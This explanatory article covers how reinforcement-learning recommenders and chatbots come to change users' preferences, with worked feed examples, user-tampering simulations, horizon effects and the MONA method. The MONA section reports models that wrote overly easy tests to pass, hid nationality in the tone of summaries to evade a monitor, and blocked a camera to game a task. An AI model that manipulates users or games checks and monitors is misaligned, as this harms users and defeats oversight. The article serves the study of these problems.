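# When AI systems model people as environment dynamics rather than as agents

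## What it means to model a person as part of the environment

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees next, and a chatbot chooses what to write back. Developers often train both by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The mathematics divides the world into an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds. In recommendation, the program is usually the agent and its users are the environment, as in *Toward Simulating Environments in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (2019).

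Modeling a person as part of the environment is convenient, but the environment is the part of the world that an agent's actions alter. When it includes a person's tastes, beliefs and habits, changing them becomes one way the agent can get reward. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is and how AI systems should model people instead.

### The Markov decision process

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines one for a news feed. The state is what the system has on record, for example a table of the user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. An action is the item, or bundle of items, that the system shows. The reward is a number computed from clicks or likes. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given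 the current state and action. These probabilities are the environment dynamics, the rules by which the system's actions change the world, which here includes the user.

The problem definition must also specify how much future rewards count. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. Other authors set a planning horizon, the number of future steps over which the system counts rewards. Training then looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, with the largest expected sum of rewards over that many steps.

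"Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. A click history is not quite enough, as Kasirzadeh and Evans show with two students. Alice and Bob have each seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their identical records put them in the same state for the system, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The user's interests are therefore a hidden variable that affects the next state, and the items shown may in turn affect those interests. Strictly, this makes the task a partially observable decision process. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that in such a process a system needs some memory of past observations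 to track what it cannot observe directly.

The user's past clicks are part of the state, their new clicks generate the reward, and the tastes that lead to those clicks are part of the transition rule. The reward function stays fixed because a click counts the same whatever the reason for it.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the same idea as a dynamical system. A user has an internal state, each output of the AI system updates it, and the updated state affects what the user does next. In their toy example, the state is attention span. Tomorrow's attention is half of today's plus the quality of the video shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays constant, attention settles at twice the quality, so halving the quality eventually cuts watch time to a quarter. Dean and colleagues note that common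 recommender designs treat a viewer's preferences as fixed, so they don't model any change the recommender causes in them.

A chatbot trained on ratings fits the same scheme. The state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the reward is a score for the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that makes higher-rated responses more likely. The scores come from several sources, and an April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. In a single exchange, the person appears mainly as the source of the reward. In a longer conversation, the person's next message is also part of the next state, so the environment dynamics include how the person responds.

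### The feed example

In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, a feed shows one user ten items, each either about cooking or designed to cause outrage. The user clicks a cooking item with probability 0.5 and an outrage item with probability 0.2. After three outrage items, the user has acquired a taste for them, and the probability of clicking one rises permanently to 0.9, while the probability for cooking items stays at 0.5.

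Suppose each click gives a reward of 1 and the planning horizon covers all ten items. Always showing cooking yields 5.0 expected clicks. Always showing outrage yields 6.9, with 0.6 from the first three items and 6.3 from the other seven. This is the only policy that maximizes expected clicks. In a feed with at least three outrage items, each cooking item lowers the expected total by 0.4 clicks, and a feed with fewer than three outrage items yields at most 5.0.

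The designer of such a feed does not have to specify anything about taste. The switch from 0.2 to 0.9 is part of the transition rule, and in training it appears only as more frequent clicks after certain sequences of items.

### Three ways to model a person

As described, the user of this feed is purely part of the environment's dynamics, a mapping from items to click probabilities with no explanation of why those probabilities change.

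One alternative is to model the user as a goal-directed agent, whose behaviour would change if its actions had different consequences for its goals. Suppose the user reads the angry items to keep up with a dispute at their child's school. When the dispute ends, or a better source of news appears, the user stops clicking on them. A model that includes this goal can predict the change, whereas a model fitted to past clicks needs new click data to reflect it.

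A system can also model the user as reasons-responsive, meaning able to recognise considerations for and against an act or belief, and to act or believe accordingly. Such a user may stop clicking after learning that a headline misquotes someone, or that the feed favours whatever makes readers angry. They may also conclude that the dispute was never worth following. Having goals does not guarantee this ability, since a chess program has the goal of winning but cannot evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

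These descriptions can all be true of the same person. A sufficiently accurate transition rule would reproduce everything a goal-directed or reasons-responsive user does, because it only has to get the probabilities right. But it does not distinguish a change that people reach by thinking from one that merely happens to them. It represents the move from 0.2 to 0.9 the same way whether the user has discovered a real injustice or picked up a bad habit.

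### The formalism, the learned model and the objective

People arguing about this subject often fail to distinguish between the formalism a designer uses to state the problem, the model of the user that a trained system ends up with, and the objective, which is the quantity that training maximises.

A designer can include the user in a decision process without giving the system a model of the user. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, recommenders normally don't try to estimate the user's hidden interests and use the record of past behaviour instead. A simple learning method only keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each state. In the feed example, such a method could come to favour outrage without representing the user's tastes.

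Whether such a system nonetheless contains a model of its users depends partly on the meaning of "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and allows that even a policy can contain a model of the world implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the idea a precise form. They consider agents that accept goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By setting such an agent either-or goals and recording which branch it pursues, one can reconstruct each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

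√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error in estimating a transition probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1 when the agent is flawless and its goals are 51 steps long. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about the transition probabilities from the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

The theorem applies only partly to users. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that every state can be reached from every other, and a permanent change in a user's taste violates the second assumption. It also concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, which fits a general-purpose chatbot better than a feed that only maximises clicks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, although the model that can be recovered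 from a randomised agent is less accurate.

The choice of objective is separate from the choice of how to model the user. A designer could give a system a detailed model of users as agents with goals and still train it to maximise clicks, and the better model would then help it get more clicks. Describing the user more fully does not settle the objective either. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider adding the person's preferences and beliefs to the state explicitly, and observe that this leaves open whose evaluation should count when the person's earlier and later selves disagree.

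### Causal influence diagrams and the control incentive

Causal influence diagrams can show which variables an objective could give a system reason to influence, even when the numerical details are unknown. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) build them from decision nodes for what the agent chooses, chance nodes (which they call structure nodes) for what the rest of the world determines, and utility nodes for reward. An arrow between two nodes means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision node marks something the agent observes before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

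A diagram of the feed has a decision node for each item shown, chance nodes for the user's taste and the click record at each step, and a utility node for each reward. One route runs from the item to the click record to the reward. The designer intends this route, in which people click because they are shown what they already like. A second route runs from the item to the user's later taste, then to a later click record and a later reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the same two routes and base their concept of user tampering on the second. User tampering means changing a user's preferences or opinions to get more reward later.

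The second route matters because of a theorem about control incentives. A system has a control incentive over a variable when it can gain reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The user's taste lies on such a path. A recommender would also gain if it could choose the opinions the user held before the feed began, but the diagram admits no control incentive over them because no directed path reaches them from the recommender's decision.

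Under the exact definition behind the test, a control incentive exists if expected reward would change when one variable took the value a different decision would have given it, with everything else kept as it is under the best policy. In the feed example, the choice of all ten items counts as a single decision. The best policy shows ten outrage items and earns 6.9 expected clicks. If those ten items stayed on the screen but the user had the taste that ten cooking items would have produced, the chance of a click on each outrage item would stay at 0.2 and the total would drop to 2.0. The difference of 4.9 clicks comes entirely from the change in the user's taste, so a control incentive is present.

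A path shows only that the diagram admits the incentive, meaning that some set of numbers compatible with the arrows would produce it. Without a path, no set of numbers would. If 0.9 is replaced with 0.6, the diagram is unchanged, but ten outrage items now bring only 4.8 clicks, so the best choice is to show only cooking, which brings 5.0. The user's taste for outrage then has no effect on clicks, and the incentive disappears. The test also requires knowing the causal structure, and it does not measure how strong an incentive is. Even when an incentive is real, a given system may not learn to act on it, as Kasirzadeh and Evans stress.

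A chatbot's diagram can be shorter. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that people must read a system's output before they rate it, so even a single exchange has a path from the output through the reader's preferences to the rating. Longer planning adds more paths, and *MONA* (2025) proves that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines what an agent intends to bring about and shows that intentions and control incentives share graphical criteria.

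### Influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues use a broader notion, the influence incentive. It exists when every best policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. In the feed example, doing nothing leaves the chance for outrage at 0.2 and the only best policy takes it to 0.9, so the click objective creates an influence incentive as well as a control incentive.

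A system can have an influence incentive without a control incentive when its influence is a by-product. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. In the ten-item feed, it would choose between cooking and outrage by coin toss. It would show at least three outrage items in roughly 19 runs out of 20, and so usually change the user's taste. The system has no control incentive because the user's taste does not affect its reward, but it does have an influence incentive.

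How much this matters depends on how well people withstand influence that the training does not aim for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to it, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such robustness is common in practice, so they chose the wider definition. But that definition requires someone to decide what doing nothing means for a feed that has to show something. In their clickbait example, they count ordinary news as inaction and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

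One proposed remedy is to have systems plan less far ahead, so that changing someone for the sake of later clicks is not worthwhile. Another keeps the user in the environment model but alters the training so that changing the user's taste no longer earns reward. A third would model users as agents whose goals the system has to discover and serve. Critics of that approach reply that people can also revise their goals, and that a system should treat them as able to respond to reasons. Others doubt that any model of the person can settle the matter, because a user's earlier self, who liked cooking, and current self, who likes outrage, may disagree about which of them the feed should please.

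## The case that such models give systems a reason to change their users

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers a content-selection algorithm whose only objective is clicks. It can get more clicks by changing people to make them more predictable than by just showing them what they already like, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the same process could push users towards extremes. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from Russell's remark that the algorithm learns to modify "the state of its environment", in this case the user's mind.

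A system can end up changing its users even if nobody intends it to. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* distinguishes this from cases where an owner steers users on purpose, for money or politics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* blames what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Clicks are an incomplete measure of what people want from a feed, and a system that maximises clicks incurs no penalty for changing the people who use it.

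The system gains when it can reliably find something the user will click. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Suppose a user wants cooking on half of all days and gardening on the others, and clicks a matching item with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.1. A system that cannot tell which day it is averages 0.5 clicks per item whatever it shows. If the user loses interest in gardening and wants cooking every day, the system averages 0.9 by always showing cooking, even though the user likes each cooking item no more than before. Similarly, the user in the feed example has an even chance of clicking a cooking item, but after the change is nearly certain to click an outrage item.

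In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell argued that a feed can move someone's beliefs and preferences a long way through hundreds of nudges a day. As evidence that people's views can be shifted, Ashton and Franklin point to people's tendency to like what they see often. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' recorded answers, and many participants then shifted their views to match.

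But Ashton and Franklin also describe how users can become more predictable even if no system has learned to make them predictable. Recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items more popular, and repeated exposure narrows people's tastes. A sceptic can add that extreme political items may attract clicks immediately, so a system might show them even if they changed nobody's mind. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the system would have recommended if its recommendations had no effect on what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans made that comparison part of their definition of user tampering.

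### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans write the user's hidden interests at step *x* as θ*ₓ*. With *Aₓ* for the recommendation, *Sₓ* for the state and *Rₓ* for the reward that the recommendation earns, the route on which user tampering depends is the path

*Aₓ* → θ*ₓ₊₁* → *Sₓ₊₂* → *Rₓ₊₁*.

The pay-off comes at least one recommendation late, and longer paths of the same kind lead to rewards much later.

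Under their first definition, user tampering is *learnable* if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the θ variables. This means it can influence the user's interests and would raise its expected reward by doing so.

The second concerns what a system has learned. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in some state, its learned policy π recommends something different from π′, the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In the feed example, π shows outrage. If the chance of a click on outrage had stayed at 0.2, training would have produced a policy that shows cooking, so the feed exploits user tampering.

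The second definition deals with the sceptic's point, because items that win clicks immediately appear in both policies. But it is broad in another way, because the policies need to differ in only one state and the change in the user can be for the better. A feed that shows a novice cook an easy recipe first, because people who manage one come back for harder ones, would count as exploiting user tampering. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can retrain a platform on real users who are immune to what they read.

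### Tampering with transitions rather than with rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that interfere with the process that computes their reward. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the mistake, and other squares let the agent switch the reward for each type of object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

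They suggest that Russell's case may belong here too. If social media algorithms are intended to serve useful content but influence people's emotions to get more likes, then they already tamper with their reward process.

Kasirzadeh and Evans agree that users resemble a reward function, since their reactions decide which recommendations earn a reward, but they reject the classification. They call changing the user transition tampering because it alters the transition function and leaves the rule that rewards clicks unchanged. In the grid, the intended reward stays the same whatever the agent does, and the agent corrupts only a working version of it. A feed, however, can change the user's interests themselves.

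This difference affects which remedies work. One remedy for reward tampering has the system judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering later versions. This has no effect when applied directly to the feed example, because the current function gives one point per click and ten outrage items still score 6.9. A second remedy, direct learning, treats the person's true preferences as unknown and their feedback as evidence about them. A third rewards the system using the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

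Everitt and colleagues state that two remedies, direct learning and the harmless-policy method, assume that the hidden reward parameters do not affect how the state develops. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that recommendation cannot meet this condition, because the hidden parameters are the user's interests and the state records the clicks those interests produce. Removing the clicks from the state would satisfy the assumption, but the system could no longer learn which recommendations succeed.

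One version of the first remedy does not depend on the assumption. In this version, the system plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later choices. For a feed, this would mean building an explicit model of the user's preferences and rewarding the clicks the model predicts, whatever the user actually does. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory, but a frozen model would underserve a user who developed an interest in politics independently of the feed.

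The classification also depends on what the designer counts as the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a standard decision process does not settle this. The answer is fairly clear when the system learns from logged clicks. But when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, the designer could reasonably count the users' judgement as part of the reward function, and changing that judgement would then be reward tampering.

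### The simulation

To test whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed of political articles. Each episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user, and each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five types of user begin with these chances of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
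|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Opposing content polarises these users. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing articles affect right-wing users in the same way, and centrists' click chances never change. No click chance can exceed 0.75, because a user who clicked on everything from one side seemed unrealistic.

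The recommender learns by tabular Q-learning, which stores its reward estimates in a table. It isn't given the users' chances of clicking. Its state consists of six counts, which record how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those were clicked. These counts have nearly two million possible combinations. Each click gives a reward of 1, and a discount factor of 0.999 makes the last click worth almost as much as the first.

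Large platforms would use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a network might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering earned more. The proof requires the Markov property, which the six counts lack because they omit the order of the clicks, but repeated training runs arrived at the same policy with small variations.

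They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. In the first quarter of an episode, the recommender mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom click them. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped.

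The middle phase increases total clicks because the simulated polarisation never fades, so even a small early effect can add up over many later articles. For a strong-left user at the start, replacing a left-wing article with a right-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 left-wing articles are still to come, the replacement makes up for this loss once it raises the chance of a click on each of them by 0.015, from 0.40 to 0.415.

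For the centrist, the recommendations followed the user's initial tastes. This is useful evidence because the same trained policy polarised only the users it could polarise. It comes close to the comparison in the second definition, although Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report a separate training run with polarisation switched off. They also tested four users who had not appeared in training, two with more extreme views and two who disliked centrist articles. The same phases appeared, so the recommender had not merely memorised the five users it was trained on.

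### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulation assumes that opposing content polarises people, so its results are not evidence for that effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the assumption on field research, but later findings are mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts a Twitter experiment in which opposing views increased polarisation with a Facebook experiment in which opposing news reduced hostility between political camps. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few such backlash effects, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no measurable change in attitudes when 23,377 users saw less from their own side and more from the other. These findings make the simulated strategy less realistic, but the general argument requires only that recommendations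 have some lasting effect on later clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses a different effect, simulating users who drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy.

The size of the reward for tampering is also unclear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then always uses the source with the best click rate so far. The two earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept producing the tampering policy even though the crude one did about as well. One could also conclude that tampering gained little, and that noise on a real platform might hide the advantage. The comparison can't show how much tampering gained, because the crude policy shows a partisan user about three opposing articles by chance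 and so also benefits from some polarisation. A better test would compare the recommender with a policy that works out which side a user is on and then avoids opposing articles.

In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) used a different model to measure how much a recommender gains by planning ahead. Users influence one another's opinions, and the recommender shows everyone the same item, which people prefer the closer it is to their own view. They compared a recommender that always matched the current average opinion with one that planned 50 steps ahead with perfect knowledge of how opinions spread. In 1,000 simulations of 20-person networks, the planner did better every time, but only marginally, and the two shifted opinions by similar amounts. The largest shift, relative to where that opinion would have settled with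 no recommender, was 92.5% with planning and 91.6% without. In this model, most of the change in people's opinions occurred even when the recommender was not trying to change them.

Planning mattered much more in a six-person network with one radical, whose opinion never moved and whom the others ignored. The planner recommended content close to the radical's view until the others had moved towards it, because one item could then appeal to everybody. Compared with the simpler recommender, it reduced the long-run mismatch between items and opinions by 57% and shifted opinions 24.9% more on average. This resembles Russell's mechanism, since a more uniform audience is easier to please. But the incentive depends on everyone receiving the same item, and a personalised feed could give the radical different articles. Sprenger and colleagues also doubt that a real system could achieve these gains,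 because it would have to infer how stubborn the radical is.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, asked how strongly a designer must penalise unwanted influence. Their objective rewards engagement and penalises three things: polarisation, departures from the opinions people would hold without recommendations, and overexposure to recommendations. They prove that under the best policy opinions settle down if

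*d* + *p* > *e*² / (4*x*),

where *e* is the largest weight on engagement, and *d*, *p* and *x* are the smallest weights on departure, polarisation and exposure. Doubling the weight on engagement therefore quadruples the combined penalty *d* + *p* that this guarantee requires. With too much weight on engagement, disagreement can increase, opinions can grow without limit, or there may be no best policy at all. Part of this follows from how they define engagement, as the user's opinion multiplied by the position recommended. An opinion of 2 matched with an item at 2 counts for four times as much as a 1 matched with a 1, so extremity pays by assumption.

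A harmful policy may also have a harmless alternative that produces as much engagement. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, paired a module that maximises engagement with one that discourages excessive sessions. With simulated users, this reduced addiction-like behaviour without lowering engagement. On a real video platform, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* found that showing less potentially objectionable content could raise engagement by up to 2%. But training a system only on engagement does not favour the harmless policy when both produce the same amount.

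Kasirzadeh and Evans say their experiment shows that a recommender *can* exploit user tampering, but reveals less about how this would look in a real system. They call for tests with deep Q-learning, longer episodes, and users whose interests also change for outside reasons. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Researchers still use the criticised design, for example in *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025). *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) replaces real users with a learned model of them. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the predicted engagement changed too. They also had recommenders interact with this simulated user for ten turns and compared the total reward, which cannot show whether a recommender serves people's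 tastes or changes them.

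## Planning less far ahead as a remedy

In the feed example, the system loses clicks while the user acquires a taste for outrage and gains them back only later. One proposed remedy is therefore to shorten the planning horizon. If the feed counts only the click on the next item, it gains nothing by changing how the user will respond to later ones.

For a user who has not yet seen any outrage items, the expected clicks are:

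| Planning horizon | Always cooking | Always outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 items | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 items | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 items | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 items | 5.0 | 6.9 |

A one-step planner recommends cooking. Creating a taste for outrage loses 0.3 clicks on each of the first three items, or 0.9 in total, and each later outrage item gains 0.4. Making up the loss takes three later items, so changing the user yields more clicks only if the planner looks at least six items ahead.

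That threshold falls if the user has already seen some outrage items, perhaps because the system was showing items at random. After two outrage items, a planner with a horizon of two steps will show outrage, since two more yield 1.1 clicks against 1.0 for cooking. After three, even a one-step planner will show it, since the next outrage item yields 0.9 clicks against 0.5 for cooking. A short horizon removes the reason to create the taste, but the system will still exploit one that arises by accident.

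### Learners that only seem short-sighted

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in some very small experiments that setting a short horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Krueger and colleagues prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, because hiding it still lets people change their minds after hearing a good argument.

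Two unit tests, which are simple tasks, check whether the incentive stays hidden. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A program that does this accepts a larger error now to make its future task easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should always defect. Cooperating fails the test because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its later situation, as the feed does when it shows the first outrage items.

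Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this loop the learners often failed, especially in large populations, partly because a defector soon has to play against its own earlier defection. It then scores worse than learners that have been cooperating, so the outer loop tends to overwrite it. Selection favours learners whose past actions have left them in a good position, even though no individual learner plans ahead. A platform that compares versions of its recommender over several weeks and keeps the one with the most clicks could select for long-term influence in the same way.

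Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a horizon of one failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. This made cooperation look better than it was. The failures occurred only when the researchers chose starting conditions that made them possible.

One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner invests in one copy, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although in small populations with very frequent selection the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed in every run with swapping.

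Swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which had ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and they used the service more if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Swapping did not noticeably reduce this. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because each copy's users develop differently, so a learner that moves between copies may need to behave differently in each.

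Recommenders in commercial use can also plan further ahead than they seem to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch during the whole session. The prediction includes the effects of later recommendations, even though each choice looks like a one-step decision. If the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions, the system approaches the policy that a long-horizon planner would find. Carroll and colleagues' argument requires accurate predictions, which they note are hard to obtain on a real platform whose users and content keep changing. Still, the period over which a company measures success may matter more than the nominal horizon of the algorithm.

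### What changes with the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons are safer, and Carroll and colleagues explain why each side can be right. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a three-step strategy from two-step episodes. It also allows more time for the rewards of influence to make up for any reward lost at first. But it can reveal later harm, and so remove a reason for influence that a short-sighted system would have.

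They prove a theorem about the second of these effects, the repayment of initial costs, in a simplified setting with finitely many states and no randomness. The person can have one of two sets of preferences, and only a particular action by the system can change the first set into the second, permanently. The system's reward at each step depends on the person's preferences at that moment, as it does when the reward is clicks. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies change the person's preferences.

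The proof works because the system loses reward only while it is changing the person, and the total gain grows with every step after that. The feed example meets the conditions if the reward for each item is its expected number of clicks. The long-run average reward is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it, so showing outrage items must be the better choice over a long enough horizon, however unpopular the first three are. Even if outrage items had a click probability of 0.01 at first, changing the person would give a higher expected total for any horizon of seven or more.

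The theorem does not apply when the change wears off. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually going negative. Influence is the best choice only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore introduce the problem, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

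Clickbait is a case in which a short planning horizon causes the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting user clicks a misleading headline with probability 0.8 and an ordinary article with probability 0.5. After a misleading headline, the user ignores further clickbait and clicks an ordinary article with probability only 0.1, but being shown one ordinary article restores their trust, whether or not they click it. A system that plans one item ahead alternates between clickbait and ordinary articles and gets 4.5 expected clicks from ten items. A system that always plans two items ahead calculates that clickbait followed by an ordinary article brings 0.9 expected clicks, while the reverse order brings 1.3. It therefore shows an ordinary article, but it repeats the calculation before each item, so it never shows clickbait and gets 5.0 expected clicks from ten items.

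Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their own version, where a system with a horizon of one shows clickbait and systems with longer horizons show news. But if the system has information about when the session will end, it shows clickbait as the last item, because the resulting loss of trust falls outside the horizon. They say YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but warn that the same change could let a recommender learn to make users addicted, which takes more steps than misleading them once.

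### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

A system trained only on immediate reward may be poor at tasks that require preparation. *MONA* describes a training method, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that tries to keep some foresight without long planning. At each step, the system maximises

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another AI model, but must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. Later rewards do not count towards earlier actions, so the system has no control incentive over later states or rewards. It does have one over the approval, since it can gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

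The Google DeepMind team that developed MONA tested it in three settings, none of which involved changing a user's preferences. They looked for reward hacking, in which a system gets high reward in a way its designers would not want. In two settings, they trained versions of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

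One model had to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set the researchers had held back.

Another model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model's decisions did not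 depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

In the third setting, a simple grid game, a program had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With a horizon of one and accurate approval, it did the task as intended. When approval was less accurate, the program needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

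The protection depends on how the overseer determines its approval. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. The feed example shows why. Suppose the overseer's approval of an item equals the number of later clicks it makes possible under the best policy. The first outrage item then scores 0.2 + 6.7 = 6.9 and the first cooking item 0.5 + 6.0 = 6.5, so a one-step planner chooses outrage. *MONA* proves that perfect approval of this kind leads to the same policy as unlimited planning. To protect the user, the overseer has to judge whether an item is good for them rather than forecast clicks.

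Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the grid game's ideal overseer with a learned one. In the original team's data, the hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and zero with MONA. Heath's learned overseer predicted how likely an action was to be intended behaviour and how likely it was to be hacking, and used the difference as approval. In the best run the program never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributed the failures to too little training. A program that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

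### Where it helps and what it costs

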